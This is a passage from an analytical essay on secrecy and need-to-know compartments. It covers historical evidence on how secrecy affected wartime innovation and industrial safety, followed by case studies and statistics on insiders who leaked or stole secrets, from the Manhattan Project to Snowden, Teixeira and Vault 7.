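A simple comparison between secret and ordinary patents would be misleading, because the office chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones over one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore relied on the fact that secrecy ended on a common date. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for a few months at most. For each filing year, he measured how secret patents differed from non-secret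 ones in the same technical class, and checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. This method works only if officials applied the same standard throughout the war, and Gross found no sign that they had raised it. He also checked patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, and found no similar pattern.

Longer secrecy meant less follow-on invention, at least for firms outside the government's wartime research programme. Relative to comparable non-secret patents, these firms' secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive at least one later citation than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. The gap came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and it faded for later ones. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work, but they did not permanently forget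 the secret inventions. Szilard alleged this kind of loss for the bomb, though Gross's figures cannot confirm his estimate of eighteen months.

Firms also moved away from fields in which their work had been made secret. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime patent applications in a field had all been made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than if almost none had, and still about 25 points less likely in 1956–60. The effect was largest for small firms. Some firms may have kept inventing in the field but stopped applying for patents, but Gross thinks this is less likely than a change of direction, because large firms would then have reacted most strongly.

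He also searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups.

The secrecy orders kept the inventions out of public view. Before 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in patents and books than other new words, and then their use jumped. This is good evidence against widespread disclosure, but it cannot rule out spying, because a foreign service would not have published what it stole. The total economic damage is uncertain, but it may have been limited, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly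 both before and after the war.

Applying these findings to compartments inside an organisation requires caution, because a secrecy order hid an invention from other firms, whereas a compartment hides it from colleagues. The order also took away the inventor's patent and often the chance to sell the product, which would discourage research even if nobody else had needed the information. The fall in citations is more relevant than the change in firms' behaviour, because it reflects what others did without access to the invention.

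The firms and universities that worked for the Office of Scientific Research and Development are the closest parallel to staff who can ask for access. They could request permission to share a secret invention with trusted people, especially military suppliers, and Gross found no detectable effect of longer secrecy on citations to their patents. Controlled sharing may have prevented the loss of citations. But these contractors also had the government as a customer and worked in a research programme that was already bringing many of the relevant experts together, so permission to share may not explain the result.

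## Does keeping staff uninformed cause accidents?

Secrecy can contribute to an accident if workers do not recognise a danger, or if operators never hear about a fault that the designers have found. People who have never heard of a hazard have no reason to ask about it. Secrecy can also make an accident worse if doctors and firemen do not know what they are dealing with.

### What Feynman found at Oak Ridge

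The best-known story of workers who did not recognise a danger comes from *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk Feynman gave about thirty years after the war. Los Alamos needed to know how much uranium-235 was in the material from Oak Ridge, but the Oak Ridge staff kept getting the measurement wrong, even with instructions. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army refused at first, because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but it eventually let him go. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. They said they would, and when he asked whether it would explode, the idea was new to them.

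If enough uranium-235 comes together it goes critical, starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The radiation can kill people nearby even if nothing explodes. The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had concluded that the plant would never hold that much, but it did not know that far less can go critical when the uranium is in water. The physicists who could have corrected the officers were in another compartment. As Feynman tells it, the Army's first reaction was to complain that the visit had upset the staff.

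Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to survey the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be kept together. When Feynman took the results to the plant, he found the situation even worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed those on the other side of the wall. Neutrons, which keep a chain reaction going, can pass through walls, so limiting the number of boxes per room might not have been enough.

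The lieutenant escorting Feynman passed on an order from the colonel in charge. Feynman was to tell the staff what to do to stay safe, but not how neutrons worked. He replied that nobody could obey safety rules without understanding them. Oppenheimer had given him an ultimatum to use if the plant's technical experts were not at the meeting. They were there, but Feynman used it against the colonel's order. He said that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

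After the briefing, the staff set up small groups to make their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plants. When Feynman returned a few months later, they showed him drawings of a new plant designed so that no single stuck valve would cause an accident. He could not read the drawings but was too embarrassed to say so, so he pointed at a symbol that might have been a valve or a window and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and found that there was a problem. They now understood the danger well enough to find the flaw themselves once someone had asked about it.

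No accident happened at Oak Ridge in this story. When Segrè visited, the plant had produced only tiny amounts of uranium-235 and the staff were still practising the chemistry, so there was time to correct the mistake. Feynman thought the plant would otherwise have blown up, but that is only his opinion, and he is the only source for the conversations.

Official records support the outline. David Hawkins, who helped run security at Los Alamos, wrote a history of the laboratory in 1946, now available from the Department of Energy. According to Hawkins, the Manhattan Project deliberately isolated Los Alamos even from the project's other sites, and the laboratory got the contacts it needed "only after the most earnest representations". Los Alamos did make safety calculations for two of the Oak Ridge plants. Hawkins credits these to groups connected with Edward Teller, the project's appointed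 consultant on the danger, and does not mention Feynman in that passage.

The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* says that Feynman went to Oak Ridge briefly to help with safety, and a local tourism article, Explore Oak Ridge's *How a 26-Year-Old Physicist May Have Saved Oak Ridge From Nuclear Disaster*, dates the visit to 1944. Both may have relied on Feynman's own account. The danger and the calculations are fairly well established, but the detail of the colonel spending five minutes at the window is not.

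Feynman tells a similar story about Los Alamos. The Army had sent young technicians there to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to explain the work, they finished nine problems in three months. They also invented a way to correct a mistake by recalculating only the numbers it had affected.

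The comparison is not a fair test, because Feynman had just taken over from a manager who was neglecting the work, and the team had started running two or three problems at once. But the new method of correcting mistakes is relevant to safety. Someone only following instructions can redo a step that went wrong, but knowing how far the mistake has spread requires understanding the calculation.

### The warning about Chernobyl's reactor

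On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. According to Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 1:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast. The control rods, which were supposed to stop the reaction, jammed before they were fully inserted.

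The reactor's designers had known for more than two years that the rods had a flaw. In some conditions, inserting them briefly increased the reaction before reducing it, which engineers call the positive scram effect. Staff had observed it while testing a new reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania. The institute that designed the reactor raised the effect with the head of another organisation in a letter dated 2 February 1984, according to an unofficial translation on the website Forgotten Chernobyl. Both organisations used post box numbers instead of names, as secret Soviet institutions did, and the translator could not identify the recipient.

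None of this was public when Soviet officials explained the accident to foreign experts in August 1986. Valery Legasov, a senior Soviet nuclear scientist, told reporters that the designer's only guilt was failing to foresee "the awkward and silly acts of the operators" (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked its safety advisory group to review the accident, and in September the group mainly blamed the operators.

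The group revised its findings in a second report, known as INSAG-7 and published as the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), because new information had come out since the first. It now put most of the blame on the reactor's design. It also reported that, after the warning, the chief designer had told the other power stations with this type of reactor that he would correct the flaw, and had recommended extra limits for their operating instructions. He did not make the changes before the accident, and the stations did not adopt the limits. The group thought that many people had believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, but they did arise at Chernobyl, in almost every detail.

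The designers and the testers at Ignalina therefore knew about the flaw, and officials and managers elsewhere knew about it to some extent. The operators on duty at Chernobyl were working from instructions that did not reflect it. The colonel at Oak Ridge had ordered that staff be kept ignorant, but nobody is known to have given such an order about these operators. The warning reached their industry and perhaps their own management, but nobody turned it into a rule or an explanation for the control room.

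Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test, replied in Nuclear Engineering International to the advisory group. Writing about a related flaw, the reactor's tendency to gain power as its cooling water boiled, he asked, "What need is there for explanation?" He argued that if a reactor could explode in conditions that operators could not avoid, the only answer was to prohibit its use.

Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but he is right that a warning helps only if staff can act on it. However, the designers left the control rods unfixed for more than two years, and a clear warning with firm limits was the best protection the operators could have had in that time.

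It is less certain that the warning would have prevented the explosion. Some engineers think the cooling water began to boil as the pumps slowed down, which was enough to make the power rise uncontrollably. Others think the shutdown was the trigger. If the boiling came first, an operator who knew about the rods could not have saved the reactor at the last moment. But if the station had adopted the designer's limits, they might have kept the reactor out of that condition.

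### The explosion at the Philadelphia Navy Yard

In late August 1944 the Army gathered ten enlisted men at Oak Ridge and asked them to volunteer for a secret job. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age* (2013), officers told them little except that the work would be very dangerous, test a new process and help to win the war. Anyone could leave the room, but nobody did. The Army sent them to a pilot plant for enriching uranium at the Philadelphia Navy Yard.

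On 2 September some of the equipment burst and released uranium hexafluoride, a toxic compound, which reacted with steam to form a highly corrosive acid. Two civilians, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, died of their burns, and three soldiers were hurt.

Accounts of the cause differ. A 1993 newspaper article describes an exploding cylinder, whereas the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice* describes Bragg and Meigs trying to clear a blocked tube. Neither account suggests that ignorance of the hazard caused the explosion. Bragg was a chemical engineer and Meigs worked for the plant's main contractor, so both probably knew what was in the equipment. The volunteers knew less, but they knew the job was dangerous.

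People who came to help, or were nearby, knew much less. General Groves immediately imposed secrecy, and the press release was titled only "Explosion at Navy Yard". The Atomic Heritage Foundation found that nobody told the firemen, or the sailors on a battleship less than 200 yards away, what was in the cloud. Even the Philadelphia coroner did not learn what had killed the two men. In the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Little known heroes of the nuclear age, part 2* (2014), Kramish recalls recovering in hospital under armed guard. A soldier who had dragged the victims outside won a medal but could not tell anyone about it until 1946.

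A Navy chaplain, Louis McDonough, got a thick coating of the substance on his hands while giving the last rites. Kramish traced him in 1980, and McDonough asked him over the telephone, "what was that yellow gas?" *Little known heroes of the nuclear age, part 3* (Y-12 National Security Complex, 2014) reproduces Kramish's account of the call. McDonough had cancer and died of a heart attack soon afterwards, and Kramish regarded him as the accident's final victim. There is no good evidence for this, because both illnesses are common and 36 years had passed since the accident.

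Secrecy probably did not cause the Philadelphia explosion, but it deprived people of information they could have used to protect themselves. A fireman who does not know he has inhaled something toxic may not see a doctor, and if he does, the doctor will not know what to look for. The number of people this harmed is unknown.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in April 1979 was far more deadly. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues went to the city to investigate. Their 1994 paper in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The true numbers may be higher, because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records.

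Meselson and his colleagues interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead to find out where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone that ran south from a military biological facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax farther south along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind on a day shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat would have caused cases wherever people bought it, not only downwind of the facility. The team concluded that the facility had released anthrax into the air.

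Some victims did not fall ill until weeks after the release. Doctors who knew the cause could have used that time to find people who had been downwind and give them antibiotics before they had symptoms. The authorities vaccinated residents but also warned them about meat, which directed attention to the wrong source. The investigation could not establish how many lives an honest announcement would have saved. That depends partly on how soon the military realised what had happened, which is also unclear.

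The secrecy continued long after it could affect the patients. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal Soviet documents from this later period. In December 1989 officials decided to keep saying that the outbreak had natural causes. The following month the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft that proposed telling Western governments the accident was under investigation. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident at the military site, and that exchanging information with the Americans would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons. A deputy foreign minister withdrew the wording the next day. Two Communist Party officials complained that he had had no right to disclose such information, even in a draft for other officials.

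In May 1990 the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective history of the weapons programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to the world, to one another and even to their president. The programme's levels of access had kept most of its scientists from learning its purpose. The same secrecy left the country's leaders dependent on the people with the most to hide, and prevented outsiders from checking whether the military had fixed the cause of the release.

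### Experts who knew the danger

Workers who fully understand a hazard also have accidents. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents in separate experiments with the same piece of plutonium. Both were measuring how close it was to going critical, so they knew better than almost anyone what could go wrong.

Daghlian was working alone late on 21 August 1945, stacking heavy bricks around the plutonium. His instruments showed that the last brick would start a chain reaction. He dropped it onto the stack as he was moving it away, and died 25 days later.

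Slotin's accident happened nine months later, on 21 May 1946. His colleague Alvin Graves, who was going to do some experiments while Slotin was away, asked for a demonstration. Slotin first said he did not have the right materials, then remembered some that were in the room for other tests and offered to do it "in about two minutes". He used a screwdriver to keep two parts of the assembly from closing, and it slipped. He knocked them apart at once, which stopped the reaction and probably saved the others, but he died nine days later.

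*Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a report that an eyewitness, Raemer Schreiber, wrote a week after Slotin's accident. Schreiber had joked that he would leave if Slotin meant to finish in two minutes, but he stayed because everyone trusted Slotin's judgement. He argued that Slotin had not been criminally negligent, because the instruments were running and the observers had accepted the procedure by keeping quiet.

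Malenfant is much more critical. He blames managers for failing to introduce proper controls after three earlier accidents, including Daghlian's, and thinks familiarity with the hazard had led people to disregard it. After Daghlian's accident, the laboratory made only one new rule, that nobody should do such experiments alone. After Slotin's, it stopped the experiments until staff could run them by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

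These deaths show that knowledge is not enough without distance, planning and someone willing to object. They do not show that informing staff is pointless, since neither physicist would have been safer if he had known less. Passing on tacit knowledge can also be dangerous. Graves asked to learn the technique by watching an expert, which put him within a few feet of the plutonium.

Secrecy might also make work safer by reducing the number of people near a hazard. Slotin's accident exposed seven scientists and a security guard to radiation, but only two of them, Slotin and Graves, were directly involved in the demonstration.

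Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that exposes everyone in the room. With eight people present, the expected number exposed is 0.008 per experiment. With two people, it is 0.002. Even if strict secrecy left those two so poorly informed that an accident became three times as likely, the expected number would be 0.006, still lower than with eight well-informed people.

This is an advantage of a short access list, but the laboratory could get the same benefit by keeping people out of the room, without withholding information. Two people working there are safer if both are well informed. Malenfant similarly recommends reducing distractions and keeping inspectors out of the room unless they have as much experience as the operators.

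### Warnings that nobody hid

Organisations can also fail to pass on warnings when no rule forbids sharing them. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in such cold weather. Their objections never reached the most senior officials responsible for the launch.

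In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's ordinary structure prevents people from learning or understanding what others know, even when nobody intends to hide anything. Specialists write for other specialists, and managers in other departments cannot judge the details. Each level of management passes a shorter summary to the one above, so doubts and qualifications tend to disappear. Safety inspectors often rely on the people they inspect for information.

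A large technical organisation would lose some of its warnings even without secrecy rules, and this structural secrecy makes it harder to blame accidents on compartments. One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether someone who tried to pass on the information would have been refused permission. Secrecy rules clearly mattered at Oak Ridge, where Feynman was refused and the staff got the information as soon as the colonel gave way. They also clearly mattered in Philadelphia and Sverdlovsk, where officials deliberately withheld the cause of the accident.

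Chernobyl is more ambiguous. The designers could write to other organisations about the flaw, and managers there may have ignored the warning because they thought it unimportant, much as Vaughan would expect. But Soviet secrecy probably made matters worse. Operators could not read about the Ignalina tests in a journal, and independent engineers could not ask in public why nobody had repaired the rods. In an open industry, managers might still have ignored the warning, but more people would have had a chance to see it.

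These cases are also famous because secrecy and danger occurred together. Measuring the effect of secrecy on safety would require accident rates for similar secret and open plants, including the many where nothing went wrong, and none of these accounts provides them. The cases establish that withholding information can create a danger and hamper the response to an accident, but they cannot show how often this happens.

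### Knowing enough to work safely

Groves wanted each worker to know what the job required and nothing else. This rule is dangerous if "the job" means only completing the task, and not completing it safely. The staff at Oak Ridge could purify uranium without knowing that it could go critical. They needed to know this only to prevent a fatal accident, so a supervisor who asked whether they could do the work without it would have answered yes.

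A better rule would distinguish what people need to know to do a task from what they need to know to do it safely. In the invented vaccine laboratory, the technician can prepare coded samples without knowing which strain they contain. To do so safely, she should know how the virus spreads, what the first symptoms are and whom to call after a spill. She also needs to understand why the precautions matter, so she can recognise a situation the instructions do not cover, such as the boxes on the other side of the wall. She does not need to know who is paying for the project or what the experiments have found.

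Safety information often reveals less than officials fear. Hydrofluoric acid, which burned the men in Philadelphia, was an ordinary industrial chemical. Groves could have told the firemen to wash it off and the doctors to treat acid burns without mentioning uranium. When Kramish later told the chaplain McDonough that the substance contained uranium, McDonough immediately asked whether it was for the atom bomb, but by then the public knew what uranium was for.

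Sometimes the information needed for safety cannot be separated from the information being kept secret. Doctors in Sverdlovsk needed to know that people had inhaled anthrax and roughly where the cloud had gone, but a map of the cloud would have pointed to the military facility. No partial disclosure could have both protected the patients and kept the secret, so the authorities had to choose.

Somebody also has to notice that safety information is missing. Segrè discovered the danger at Oak Ridge by accident, on a visit about a measurement. An organisation can rely less on luck by sending people who understand the hazards to inspect every compartment, with the authority to stop work until the staff know enough. But these inspectors would work across compartments, as Koval did in his radiation safety job.

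## How do insiders get past compartments?

Insiders rarely have to break into a compartment. Often they already have access because their work requires the knowledge or because they run the computers that store several compartments' files. Sometimes the rules restrict access but the network does not enforce them, and sometimes people who are not on the access list see restricted material while doing another job nearby. Stricter need-to-know rules would help in some of these cases, but they cannot exclude insiders whose work requires the knowledge.

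### Experts who needed the access

Peter Williams was a general manager at an American defence contractor that made hacking tools for the United States and selected allies. Over three years he stole eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The department does not name his employer, but CyberScoop identifies it as Trenchant, a unit of L3Harris. Williams's written contracts with the broker promised him further payments for supporting the components he had sold. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets in October 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods.

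The deals were worth up to $4 million to Williams, and he admitted that they cost his employer $35 million. Restricting junior staff's access would not have stopped him. Under a need-to-know rule, rank alone does not justify access, but a general manager can usually argue that he needs it to oversee what his teams make. Williams's seniority also protected him from suspicion. When the company learned in 2024 that one of its tools had leaked, it put him in charge of the internal investigation, according to prosecutors. An investigator from outside his chain of command could at least have considered him a suspect.

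Linwei Ding, an engineer who joined Google in 2019, had a much less senior job. He worked on the infrastructure of the data centres where Google trains AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* lists their subjects, including two kinds of chip system, a networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. One engineer probably did not need all of this, so narrower access might have reduced what he took, although it would not have protected the part he worked on.

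While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that one of the company's documents claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He was therefore offering investors his own experience as well as Google's technology. Files are more useful to a buyer who also gets someone able to explain them, and access rules cannot remove what an engineer has learned on the job.

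A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding on the remaining counts to one day less than a year in prison. He exceeded the standard range of zero to six months because he thought that range did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Williams's sentence for the same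 kind of offence was more than seven times as long. A company that relies on the courts to deter its staff therefore cannot predict how strong the deterrent will be.

Bruce Ivins is a less certain example. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Ivins was a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone, but no court ever tested the evidence.

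The government had traced the anthrax in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care, partly by comparing genetic variants. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed this work and found that the results were consistent with the government's account but linked the anthrax to the flask less strongly than the Justice Department had claimed. The science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The committee did not assess the rest of the case, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory, so its review does not settle whether he was guilty.

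If Bruce Ivins did send the 2001 anthrax letters, a compartment could not have stopped him without also stopping his research. He was one of the Army's leading anthrax experts and looked after the flask of spores that investigators linked to the letters. Investigators also had to rule out more than a hundred other people who had access to material from the flask.

### Administrators and support staff

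Edward Snowden, who revealed the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme in 2013, worked as a systems administrator for contractors to the agency. Administrators need broad access to keep computers running, but they seldom need to read the files on them. A committee of the US House of Representatives later said Snowden had copied about 1.5 million documents. Journalists published only a small fraction of that number, and Snowden disputes the committee's account. Even a much lower number would be far more than most intelligence analysts could justify needing for their work.

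The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, responded by announcing that administrators would need a second person's approval for sensitive actions. He also planned to replace about 90 per cent of the agency's roughly 1,000 administrators with automated systems. Under the leak model, administrators were the right target, because the few people who work across compartments account for most of the risk of full exposure. But in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

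Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared secret intelligence with friends on Discord, an online chat service. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

The Air Force inspector general's report, released in December 2023, found that Jack Teixeira's job gave him access to a large intelligence system, but that much of what he read there was unrelated to his work. His unit had also encouraged support staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. The inspector general thought these briefings gave them more secret information than they needed and blurred the need-to-know principle. Explaining the purpose of the work was reasonable, as it was with the technicians Feynman briefed at Los Alamos, but a network technician can understand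 why soldiers depend on his network without hearing the week's intelligence.

Well before Teixeira's arrest, colleagues saw him taking notes on intelligence, and supervisors told him to stop looking for it, but he carried on. At least three people in his chain of command knew of up to four incidents that they should have reported. Some of them kept quiet because they feared security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that a report from any one of them would probably have ended the disclosures several months earlier.

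The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander. It also gave the group's intelligence mission to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). These penalties make it riskier to ignore a warning, but they do not address the fear of overreaction. They may increase it, since a supervisor now knows that a single report could have serious consequences for the whole unit.

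### Rules that the network did not enforce

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called this the largest data loss in the agency's history. The investigators concluded that an employee had stolen the material in spring 2016 from a network where programmers developed the tools. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. Senator Ron Wyden published a redacted part of the report that prosecutors had used as evidence in a criminal trial.

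The investigators found that most of the sensitive tools on this CIA network "were not compartmented", although the agency is known for strict need-to-know rules. Users shared administrators' passwords, and old data stayed available to them indefinitely. Every programmer with such a password therefore had something close to a cross-compartment role, whatever their job title. Officials had nevertheless certified the network, which met all the agency's requirements at the time.

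The investigators blamed a culture in the CIA unit that put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. The unit was under pressure to produce tools quickly, and it built its own network that the agency's main computer department, which had better security, didn't control. Its staff ignored security for much the same reasons that Oppenheimer gave for openness at Los Alamos. But the unit drifted into openness over several years, whereas Los Alamos had a deliberate policy that Groves and Oppenheimer had argued over.

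One folder on the network, which held the final versions of the tools, was better protected than the rest. The investigators judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it. WikiLeaks had published older versions of some tools, although the newer ones in the folder would have been easier to use. The extra protection may have kept the folder from being taken, but its size of several terabytes would also have made it harder to remove.

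The CIA could not determine how much data it had lost. Its estimates ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes because nobody had monitored what users did on the network. It did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it a year later. The investigators admitted that if the thief had secretly given the data to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known. They recommended separating the knowledge, the tools and the people with physical and technical barriers as well as rules.

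### Seeing secrets in passing

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering company that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriched uranium for nuclear power stations, a process that can also produce material for bombs. Khan's job concerned metals, but his employers let him visit the enrichment plant, and in 1974 they lent him to a team that was translating secret German design documents into Dutch. He spent about two weeks in the building where the team worked, with little supervision.

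A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious of Khan and warned his superiors, who did not act. The company moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, and that December he left for Pakistan with knowledge of the designs and the firms that supplied the parts. He then led Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served him the summons.

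Khan needed to read the documents to translate them. The mistake was to give him the task because he was available and knew the languages, without asking what else he could do with the contents. A translator with no engineering training would have learned much less, though perhaps made some errors. The list of suppliers is also an example of aggregation. Each firm knew that it sold parts to the consortium, but someone who knew all the firms could try to buy a whole plant piece by piece.

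Randy Jeffries got access through an even lower-level job. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how he worked, without a clearance, as a messenger for a Washington company that typed up testimony for congressional committees, some of it top secret. After two months, he took home a pile of secret pages he was supposed to destroy and offered them to Soviet officials. The FBI caught him in 1985. Congress relied on the company to protect its secrets, but the company had lied to government auditors about its procedures.

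### What is known about Americans who spied

These are individual cases, and famous ones may be unusual. Katherine Herbig's report for a Department of Defense research centre is more systematic. She used mainly press accounts, court records and books to study 209 Americans who began spying or committed related offenses between 1947 and 2015. Most passed government secrets to foreign states, but her figures also include people who leaked to the press, acted as unregistered foreign agents, broke export controls or stole commercial secrets.

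| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Recruited | 33 | 27 | 27 | 87 |
| Caught before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Lasted less than a year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
| Lasted one to five years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 |
| Lasted five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
| Mainly wanted money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
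| Mainly had divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Were mainly disgruntled | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |

More of the spies volunteered than were recruited, as was also true of the known spies at Los Alamos. An organisation that looks only for approaches by foreign agents would therefore miss most spies. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87 recruits, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30. The leak model assumes that people leak independently, but that assumption fails when an insider recruits a brother or an old friend.

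Money was the most common main motive, although the spies usually earned little. Of the 172 whose payments Herbig could establish, 94 received nothing, and only four made a million dollars or more. Since 1990, divided loyalties (a commitment to another country or cause) have been almost as common a motive as money. Disgruntlement was rarely the main motive, but it played some part for 59 of the 209 spies. These judgements about motive are uncertain because they often depend on what spies said about themselves after their arrest.

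Some people spied without any current access. Of those who began after 1990, 44 per cent held no clearance when they started, and many of them were accomplices of someone who did. Across the whole period, ten people relied on what they remembered after losing access. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, wrote down secrets from memory for a contact he thought was Russian but who worked for the FBI. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer already in prison for spying, used his son to sell Russia more of what he remembered, including details of the investigation that had caught him.

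Herbig finds it heartening that the share of spies who lasted at least five years fell from 37 per cent in the first period to 26 per cent in the second and 18 per cent in the third. But the first fall occurred entirely because more people were caught before they passed anything. Among those who did pass information, the share rose slightly, from 40 per cent to 42 per cent, before falling to 25 per cent. Part of the later fall may also be due to the data ending in 2015. Someone who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and those who started earlier but had not yet been caught are missing from the data.

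Like the scandals Grimes studied, these are only the cases that came to light, and Herbig has no doubt that others remain secret or undiscovered. If we roughly assume that an average of three million Americans held clearances over the whole period, her 209 people amount to about one per million clearance holders a year, a quarter of the lowest leak rate Grimes estimated. This is a minimum, and nobody knows how far the true rate exceeds it. The sample probably also exaggerates how careless insiders are, because careful ones are harder to catch. A security officer who learned only from these cases might look for sudden wealth and embassy visits and miss a colleague who avoided both.

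### From need-to-know to sharing, and back

The attacks of 11 September 2001 convinced many American officials that compartments had become too strict. CIA officers had known in early 2000 that one of the future hijackers had flown to the United States, but the FBI began looking for him only in late August 2001. The national commission that investigated the attacks argued in 2004 that need-to-know assumes somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. This difficulty, which the technician and director in the invented laboratory also face, may have delayed the FBI's search by more than a year. The commission wanted agencies to treat sharing as a duty.

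Agencies then opened many of their files to one another. The State Department put a large collection of diplomatic cables on a secret military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 of these cables along with hundreds of thousands of military reports. Many of the cables concerned countries that had nothing to do with the war. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison in 2013, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

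The State Department disconnected its cables from the military network within weeks of their publication. In October 2011 Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats and created a task force to oversee them. But the older arrangements survived in many places. The CIA lost the Vault 7 files more than four years after the order, and Teixeira began sharing intelligence more than ten years after it.

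The commission had proposed a network on which people from different agencies could search for information, with controls on access to each item rather than to the whole network. An analyst in Iraq could then have learned that relevant cables existed and requested them, without being able to copy a quarter of a million. The agencies began sharing information before they adopted the controls. Manning's disclosures are therefore good evidence against giving a whole workforce access to a large archive, but weaker evidence against sharing across compartments when someone checks each request.

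The two kinds of failure are also hard to compare. The government could count and assess the documents Manning leaked, but an attack that sharing prevented may leave no trace. The most recent failure is therefore likely to influence the rules too much.

### Protection inside the compartment

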